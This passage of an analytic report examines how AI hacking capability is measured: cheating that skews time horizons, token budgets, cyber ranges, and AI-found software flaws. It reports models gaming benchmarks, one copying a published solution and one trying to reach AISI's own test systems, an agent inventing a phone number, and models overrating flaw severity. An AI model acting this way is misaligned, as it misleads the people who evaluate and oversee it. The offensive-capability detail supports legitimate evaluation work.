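| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons on software tasks double every 4.2 months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Each way of treating runs in which the model cheated has its own bias. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval extends to more than a year.

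METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend. The 11.3-hour figure fits that judgement, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

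### What more tokens buy

A small token budget makes a score too low if the agent runs out of tokens while it is still making progress. Until late 2025 this seldom mattered, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

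In those tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points each, so the next 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens. Higher scores therefore become expensive, although the initial cost is low. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. The studies that best document inflated scores, by Milner and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, also held scores down, because they stopped any attempt that reached about $3 and marked it as a failure.

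*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plotted success against tokens used in hacking and other fields, with five attempts at each task. On 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. On the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget also added 0.3 points. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, and a hacking agent can run its exploit and see whether it works. In these tests the software also told the agent whether each flag was right, much as a real intruder can tell whether an attack has worked.

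Budget caps distort time horizons in particular, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task, *C*, with the time a human expert needs, *T*, and found roughly

$$C \propto T^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

A task that takes a person eight times as long needs four to eight times as many tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. A fixed token cap cuts off long tasks but not short ones, and the long tasks determine the horizon. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

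The larger budget also made progress look faster, because newer models gain more from it than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the smaller budget. A horizon that doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one.

Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with five times the tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the work, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. The model therefore got a second attempt at those tasks as well as a bigger budget, while its successes, some of which may have been lucky, were not rerun. Some of the gain probably came from the extra attempt, so the increase is an upper estimate of the effect of the tokens alone, although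 its direction agrees with AISI's results.

Tokens are only one part of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. AISI acknowledges that the simple agent software it uses to measure time horizons also lowers success rates. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores by 6.4 to 17.3 points on five benchmarks outside cyber security. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't.

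### Refusals and broken tasks

A model with its safeguards on may refuse a hacking task, which the marking program then records as a failure. The effect on the score can range from nothing to a zero for a model that declines every task, however able it is. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks for cyber agents for concentrating on proficiency and neglecting when an agent should refuse. A single success rate can't measure both. Refusals are a real limit on harm for a company worried about what its customers might do with a product, but they obscure the result for a government asking what the same model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. Testers who want to measure ability therefore ask developers for a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI, for example, gave METR what it called a "railfree"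 version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one.

Some tasks are broken. Lee and colleagues found faults in 26 of the 210 puzzles in the NYU suite. Five were in the wrong category, and the other 21 had missing files, incomplete materials or a set-up that didn't match the puzzle. *Watching Agents Work*, from the security company ProjectDiscovery, excluded six of 60 web targets before scoring. About a tenth of the tasks in each set may have been unsolvable as built, so with those tasks included, a perfect agent could have scored as little as 90%. Weak models would lose less, because they would have failed many of those tasks anyway.

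Broken tasks can also push a score up. Milner and colleagues describe a Cybench run in which Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target because the network connection kept failing. It took the flag from the organisers' published solution instead, and the benchmark recorded a success. In another case, AISI accidentally made a task unsolvable, and the model tried to get into AISI's own test systems.

### When every model passes

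A test also stops being useful once models have mastered it, which researchers call saturation. A saturated score may be accurate, but it no longer shows which of two models is better or how much more either could do. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the research organisation RAND, describes an example. RAND gave people eight hours to solve a set of hard hacking puzzles with the best chatbots of August 2025, and even participants with some security background struggled. In 2026, people without any security expertise could solve all of the puzzles with AI agents.

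AISI's time horizons have the same problem at the long end, where Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. Suppose a weaker model could solve only 60% of all possible eight-hour tasks. If the six were a random sample of those, its chance of solving all of them would be 0.6⁶, or a little under 5%. AISI's result therefore makes a success rate much below 60% unlikely, but six tasks are too few to distinguish 75% from 99%. Running the same six tasks more often wouldn't help, because AISI needs more long tasks.

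A tight token cap, like the one AISI uses for its horizons, delays saturation by making models fail more tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that saturated tests can still show which models succeed more reliably or at lower cost.

### Can testers separate the model from the test?

Most of this evidence supports Kapoor and colleagues, but their expectation that benchmarks will become noisier as agents become more capable holds more clearly for token budgets than for cheating. Newer models lose more under a fixed token cap. However, AISI found that more capable models didn't cheat more often, and it attributes the differences in cheating largely to how developers train each model.

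If a task is broken or exposes its flag, testers could repair it to get the correct score, but no token budget is the correct one. A model with 50 million tokens can do things that the same model can't do with 2 million, and both results reflect its ability. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want testers to publish success rates across a range of budgets, which also lets readers see whether the model was still improving when the test stopped.

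Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, real task, people help it past irrelevant obstacles, and testers read everything it did. In their first trial, an agent built a simple phone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. People stepped in five times, only once to make up for a mistake by the agent. The logs also showed that it invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which a pass/fail score would not have shown. But one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. Such trials can't rank models, and an agent with internet access may have looked up the answer.

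Testers can also read the logs of ordinary benchmark runs, and there seems to be no easy substitute. Milner and colleagues tried to spot unsupported flags by searching for keywords in the command that first produced the flag, but the search marked genuine flags as suspicious almost as often as unsupported ones (28.2% versus 29.0%). Outsiders can check this reading only if the testers release the logs, as Kapoor and colleagues did for their app. Testers of hacking ability have reason to hesitate, because their logs may contain working attacks.

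## What do tests on realistic networks and live systems add?

A capture-the-flag task ends when the agent recovers the hidden string, but an intruder who has obtained a password still has to work out which machines it opens, choose where to go next and recover when something fails. Testers use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to examine that part of an attack. Irregular has also begun giving agents goals on real phones, databases and browsers without telling them where the weak points are. Both kinds of test are closer to a real attack than a capture-the-flag task is. But a range can take months to build and a single run can last more than a day, so the published results come from a few networks and about ten runs per model.

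### How a cyber range works

AISI at first adapted public hacking puzzles. It moved to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and gave a poor picture of how defenders monitor a network, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025).

Specialists build a range by setting up a network of virtual computers that run ordinary operating systems and services. In most of AISI's ranges, they plant weaknesses in a sequence, so that exploiting each one opens the way to the next. The agent starts where an intruder would be just after getting into the network. It receives a goal and works towards it without human help.

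Because the weaknesses form a sequence, testers can count how many steps an agent completed as well as whether it finished. Finishing is a much stricter measure. If a range has 32 equally hard steps and allows one try at each, an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes in about 19% of runs (0.95³²), while one that succeeds at 99% finishes in about 72%. Both agents would look nearly perfect on a set of separate puzzles. Real agents can usually retry a failed step, so a long chain lowers their completion rate less than this, but a range can still separate models that have mastered the puzzles because small differences in reliability add up over many steps.

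### AISI's ranges up to December 2026

The Last Ones is a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network with roughly 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, compared with 12 hours for the longest task in AISI's narrow suite.

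In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The later checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

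AISI built a route for the models to find into both of these ranges. A failure is therefore easy to interpret, because the model missed a route that existed, but a success is harder to apply to real networks, where nobody has deliberately built in a complete route.

Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), has no planted attack route. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the range and the test. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research parts. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and each computer runs endpoint protection, software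 that blocks or reports suspicious behaviour. The agent started with a computer connected to the network but no login for the company's systems, and its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part.

AISI spent five months on the range. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards off.

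| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 runs |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of its predecessor's time, at about 40% of the cost. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens. The "five hours" in several news reports refers to its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even the typical run is very cheap compared with five months of specialists' work, though its cost covers only the model's tokens and not an attacker's other expenses.

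How the models reached the goal is also evidence, which a pass rate would not record. AISI's technical report describes them forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. An agent can get a long way on a range with a planted route by recognising standard weaknesses, but the builders and reviewers of this range had tried to leave no such weaknesses.

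Failures are hard to interpret when a network has no known route to the goal. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, the models might have been too weak, or the network might have had no way through. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about the model only because the two newer models showed that the goal was reachable.

### The error in the router

Zero Energy had one accidental weakness. AISI had misconfigured the range's router, so the models could reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines as AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they began where an intruder would be after getting past the outer defences, which security testers call "assumed compromise".

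The runs therefore don't show that the models can get into such a network from outside, but they do show that a model with a foothold and no credentials can reach the most protected part of it without human help. In most of the earlier ranges the agent also started inside, so Zero Energy remains a harder version of the same test. Real networks also contain mistakes of this kind, and nobody caught this one before the test, although a specialist contractor and a government agency had both worked on the design. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to start models both outside and inside it. The outside runs will give the first direct evidence on whether models can get in.

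### What ten runs can support

Six successes in ten runs don't mean that a model's true success rate is 60%. A model that would succeed half the time over thousands of runs could easily manage six out of ten. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical method that works reasonably well for small numbers, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. If *n* is the number of runs and $\hat p$ the share that succeeded, the two ends of the interval are

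$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

Here *z* sets the confidence level and equals 1.96 for 95%. For 6 of 10, the bracket is 0.792 ± 0.359 and the divisor is 1.384, so the interval runs from 31% to 83%. For the other results, the same calculation gives very wide intervals on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and narrower ones on Zero Energy.

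| Range | Model | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| | GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| | GPT-5.5, later test | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
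| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap across most of their length, but overlap alone doesn't prove that the versions are equally good. If they were equally good and the nine successes had fallen among their twenty runs by chance, the later version would have got six or more of them about 18% of the time. The increase from 3 to 6 successes is some evidence of improvement, but it is too weak to show that the model became twice as good. GPT-5.5's two results differ by a single run, which is no evidence of any change.

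The clearest finding from The Last Ones is that some models can complete it at all. One genuine success is enough to establish that, and a low success rate may not matter much to an attacker who can try again. At a 30% success rate, five tries would produce at least one success 83% of the time. At the ends of the interval, 11% and 60%, that figure would be 44% and 99%. This assumes that a failed try has no consequences for the attacker, which is true on these ranges but often false on a network that people are monitoring.

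Twelve successes in twelve runs support a stronger claim, that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve Zero Energy at least three times in four if AISI kept running it. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower the bottom of its interval from 74% to 65%, which changes little. Mathur doesn't report how many runs GPT-5.6 Sol had, so the same calculation can't be done for its failures.

However, these intervals describe only what would happen if the same model attacked the same network again. Zero Energy is one network with a particular set of hidden mistakes, so a hundred more runs would narrow the interval without showing whether the model could break into a company with a different design. Testers need more networks for that, but they can't build many because each takes five months. Irregular avoids part of this problem by using existing products.

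### Real products with no planted flaw

In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, each challenge combines a real product, a goal and a fixed starting position. The product may be a physical phone, a router, a database or a hosted service, and it keeps its normal defences where the test set-up allows. Irregular plants no flaws in it, but some challenges, which are marked separately, use an old version of a product with a publicly known flaw. The goal is an outcome, such as reading the messages on the phone, and Irregular suggests no route to it. The starting position sets the agent's access, tools, information and budget. To prove success, the agent must produce a hidden value that becomes visible only when it achieves the goal.

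Nobody knows the solution to such a challenge, so Irregular can only estimate how hard it is. Before any model tries it, Irregular rates it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The rating depends on how exposed and readable the code is, how closely researchers have examined it, how often they have found flaws in it, how strong its protections are, how much access the agent starts with and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. For a phone or other device, Irregular starts from the nearest piece of software that it can rate, such as the browser, and multiplies that rating by separate factors for the way in, the goal and the device's settings. After the runs, it compares these predictions with the models' results.

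Irregular also gives partial credit, using markers placed in the product that an agent could see only by getting past a defence. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning while it is working through the browser, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal. Software checks what it can verify directly, and experts judge the rest with help from an AI grader that Irregular has calibrated against their marks. The partial scores are less objective than the full ones because they rely partly on judgement.

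Real products change, so Irregular also freezes the benchmark into dated snapshots that fix the software versions, goals and scoring rules. But a flaw that was secret in June may be public by September, and a model tested in September could then use the published description. Irregular therefore treats two scores as comparable only if they come from the same snapshot and the same time, so tracking progress over a year requires rerunning older models alongside the new ones.

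Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on one snapshot, working with OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Chance is much less of a concern with 226 challenges than on a range. The Wilson intervals for the two totals, 11% to 20% and 32% to 45%, are far apart.

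The difficulty bands are less convincing, because in these results the three lower bands didn't sort the challenges by how hard they were for the models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better as the predicted difficulty rose from Easy to Hard, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. This may be because the predictions rely on features that make a product hard for human researchers, such as long scrutiny and complicated code, while models may find other things hard. Irregular warns that individual predictions can be wrong and recommends reading results across the whole suite. Until it recalibrates the bands, it is safer to read a statement such as "GPT-6 Astra solves 39% of Hard challenges" as a description of performance on that set of tasks than as a measure of how difficult a challenge the model can solve.

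The zeros in the Elite band should also be read with caution. Irregular reports only a percentage for each band, not the number of challenges, and 0% of a handful is much weaker evidence than 0% of fifty. If the band held ten, for example, a model that could solve a fifth of all such challenges would still fail all ten about 11% of the time. As with Zero Energy, some Elite challenges may also have no solution. The zeros do fit Irregular's overall judgement that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

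That judgement seems to conflict with AISI's statement that the same model compromised a hardened network. The two organisations probably mean different things by a hardened target. A company network has many machines and services, and an attacker needs only one weak connection between them, while a single well-protected device has far fewer places to look for a weakness. AISI had also switched off some protections, as had Irregular in at least one challenge. GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox, a barrier that would normally have contained the damage. A complete attack on an ordinary copy of the browser would also have had to get past the sandbox.

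Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from zero to every completed run on Zero Energy, AISI's single network, but only from 15% to 38% across the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber. These results are compatible because a single all-or-nothing target exaggerates the difference between a model just below the required level and one just above it, while a large set of varied targets spreads the change out. The rise from 27% to 59% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, falls in between. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten, which means it succeeded in about two-thirds of its runs on those nine and was not yet reliable.

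### What the tests leave out

AISI lists many differences between Zero Energy and a real company. Some make the result higher than it would be in a real attack, others make it lower, and one could do either.

| Condition in the test | Effect on the result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No security team, human or AI | Too high | Nobody investigates the agent or cuts it off during a run of 15 hours or more |
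| No penalty for being noticed | Too high | The agent can use conspicuous methods and repeat them until one works |
| Some Windows protections off | Too high | They did not work well with the range's virtual machines, so AISI disabled them |
| No updates from September 2026 or later | Too high for firms that patch quickly | Later updates might have closed a route |
| Router error | Too high for attacks from outside | The agent skipped the outer defences |
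| No real users | Too low | The agent had nobody to deceive and no careless habits to exploit |
| No forgotten or outdated systems | Too low | These often give an intruder an easier route |
| No internet access | Too low | The agent could not look anything up or fetch tools |
| Limited budget and agent software, no human guidance | Too low | AISI expects that improving any of these could raise the results |
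| No cloud identity services | Unclear | A specialist provider may run logins more securely, but links between cloud and office systems add places for mistakes |

Most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins, and AISI acknowledges that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual. A model's success on Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a firm whose logins all go through a large cloud provider.

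In The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' technical ability, since more money, better software or an expert partner could only help. But the findings are not necessarily a floor for the chance of a successful attack on a company with staff watching its network, because two of the biggest things the test leaves out would lower that chance. The NCSC warns, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

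Irregular's results suggest that the lack of defenders watching for intruders is an especially important gap. On its short single-skill tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% and 85%. In evasion, or avoiding detection, it scored 52%, against its predecessor's 51%. The newer model therefore improved more at reaching its goal than at staying hidden, and AISI's range tested only the ability to reach the goal. A model that takes 15 hours and leaves obvious traces could score 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy and still fail against a competent team monitoring the network. How often that would happen is unknown, because a model's behavior when it has no reason to hide doesn't show how well it could hide.

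Some researchers have begun to add defenders to the test network. One set of 20 experiments pitted AI agents configured to imitate five known hacking groups against AI defenders on two commercial ranges with monitoring software, one modelled on a business network and the other on military infrastructure. The attackers compromised between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the business network, but did not repeat this on the military one. Defenders and monitoring software were therefore not enough by themselves to keep the attackers out. The results also differed between the two networks, which is another reason not to generalise from Zero Energy alone. Since the defenders were AI agents too, the experiments don't show how a human security team would have done.

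Irregular says it could add detection to FrontierCyber by requiring the agent to reach its goal without setting off chosen alerts. That would add the missing penalty for being detected, but the test would still lack real users and a company's mix of old and new systems. To include those, an organisation has to run the test on its own network.

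## What do software flaws found by AI prove?

AISI built Zero Energy, and Irregular chose the goals in FrontierCyber. When a model instead finds a mistake that nobody planted in the code of a browser or an encryption program, the target is software that people already use, and its makers can confirm and fix the mistake. That is good evidence that the model can find flaws, but it isn't evidence of an attack, because nobody breaks into anything. The results are also hard to compare, since each search covers different programs on a different budget, and nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

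The largest public record of software flaws found by AI comes from Project Glasswing, the programme behind Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. The partner organisations search their own products and publish little about what they find. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports flaws to the people who maintain each program, often volunteers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only this open-source part.

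### From candidate to repair

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In late July, Garrity (2026) traced 126 published CVEs to those findings in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, and could confirm that attackers had used only one. That is one CVE for every 183 findings. A finding goes through several stages before it gets a CVE, and most of these had not passed the first, so the low ratio does not show that the rest are worthless. The figures that follow are the counts for each stage on Anthropic's dashboard (2026) as of 2 November, then VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws from a week later.

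| Stage | Count | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | A model suspects a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm has examined it |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judged the flaw real |
| Reported | 5,087 | The maintainers have a report, though no firm had checked 3,225 of these |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers replied, not necessarily to agree |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a repair, which users may not have installed |
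| Given a CVE | 230 | The flaw has a number in the public catalogue |
| Exploited | 2 | Somebody used the flaw in a real attack |

The biggest drop, from 37,966 to 6,376, occurs because nobody had yet reviewed the other 31,590. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed, but that rate can't safely be applied to the rest because Anthropic has the flaws that look most serious reviewed first.

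Anthropic says that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report. Between May and November, Anthropic added about 15,000 candidates but sent only about 3,500 reports. In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the backlog would take 2.4 years to clear. At the pace of the following five months it would take more than four years, though many candidates will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes. Meanwhile, other people are finding some of the same flaws. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published ones before Anthropic reported them.

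### Overloaded maintainers or weak findings?

VulnCheck's November analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026), uses a much lower figure of 217 repairs. The figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list that first shows each finding only as a digital fingerprint, so that anyone can later check the published details against it. Another 4,866 entries had been reported to maintainers but were not marked fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) calls these entries validated, which is too generous because many reports were sent out unchecked.

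Cornelißen compared the 217 fixes in the ledger with the 629 on the dashboard for the same day. Anthropic counts a repair on the dashboard once maintainers have released it, whether or not they answered the report, and the ledger evidently lags behind. Garrity counted only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November, from 202 to 217. Over the same period the dashboard figure rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) had noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The claim that repairs have stalled therefore rests mostly on a ledger that is updated slowly, though Garrity is right that Anthropic's own records don't agree with each other.

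Even on the higher figure, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share had at least doubled since 22 May, when the dashboard showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, as quoted by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May. Most reports were still inside the 90 days the industry customarily allows for a fix before publication. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those fixes. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason probably still applied to many reports in November, because the number of ledger entries marked as reported or fixed had more than doubled since September.

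Garrity suspects that the findings are also weaker than Anthropic suggests, and the best evidence for this concerns severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own figures from May also support Garrity's suspicion. Of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were high or critical.

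Garrity also asks how the rate of confirmed flaws could rise to 94.2% while the ledger accumulated 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Most of the explanation is that the rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers decline to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). A duplicate is a real flaw that Anthropic has listed twice, so it doesn't make the 94.2% wrong. But more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates, so the headline total is a poor count of distinct flaws.

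Cases without the overload can help separate its effects from those of weakness. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. The tool used Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Cornelißen's firm runs a small AI search of open-source projects and checks every finding by hand before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Both figures come from people describing their own product, as do Anthropic's, and Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Still, they suggest that much of the gap comes from the number of unchecked reports and from who has to deal with them.

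### What curl's maintainers accepted

The dashboard does not track whether maintainers agree that a flaw is a security problem, but the maintainers of curl have published their verdict on one set of reports. Curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. In May 2026 somebody used Mythos Preview to scan its 178,000 lines of code for the project and sent over five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, reports in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that after some hours of work the team accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

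In November curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends its findings directly to maintainers, and received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. Stenberg (2026) gives the project's verdicts on them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but no security problem | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed change that would have created the flaw | 1 |

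Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Some of the difference is because curl recently raised its bar for what counts as low severity. About 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of these 45.

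Results elsewhere were better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, across 48 projects. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or duplicated, and one was invalid. The scanner had rated all 97 high or critical, whereas it had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings low. The testers also would not have to repair the flaws themselves. But it is hard to dismiss the praise of Anton Arapov, a maintainer of the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, who called Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better.

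Curl is an unusually hard test because many people and tools had already searched it for flaws. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. In May, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, though he also thinks AI tools in general find flaws far better than older automatic tools. He partly concedes that his low count doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with its rivals, because the first tools to scan a program can find the easy flaws before the others.

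AI's effect on curl is clearer from the project's totals than from which model found what. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* gives a count of 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026 by mid-November, compared with 188 published in the project's whole history up to May. All of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI to some degree, and invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The reports are accurate, very long, and often concern combinations of settings that no real user would choose. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can share the work, although this shows attackers the flaws slightly earlier.

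### Firefox before and after

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has paid engineers and decides for itself what counts as a security fix, so its monthly total of fixes is a better measure than a count of candidate flaws. The chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows 17 to 31 fixes in every month of 2025, then 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla fixed more security bugs that April than in all of 2025, when it fixed 258.

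Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) credits AI with 271 of the April fixes, 180 of them high severity. The other 152 alone are about seven times the 2025 monthly average. Either AI helped find some of those too, or Mozilla's staff were also searching harder. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* mentions help from other AI models, which makes the first explanation likely. A before-and-after count can't separate the model's effect from that of the new software around it and the extra attention. Anthropic comes closest to comparing models. It says Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though the code and the method may have changed.

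It is also uncertain how many of these flaws an attacker could have used. According to Willison, Firefox's existing defences stopped many of the AI system's attempts to exploit the flaws it had found.

### How many flaws did the search miss?

On 24 August 2026 Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool returned an empty list. The security firm AISLE then ran its own AI system on the same program. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) writes that the system produced 29 reports within a day and eventually six CVEs. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but the dates are public and the CVEs exist. An empty scan therefore shows only that one set-up could find nothing more, not that the program has no flaws. Anthropic's scanner also found five more low-severity flaws in curl that November.

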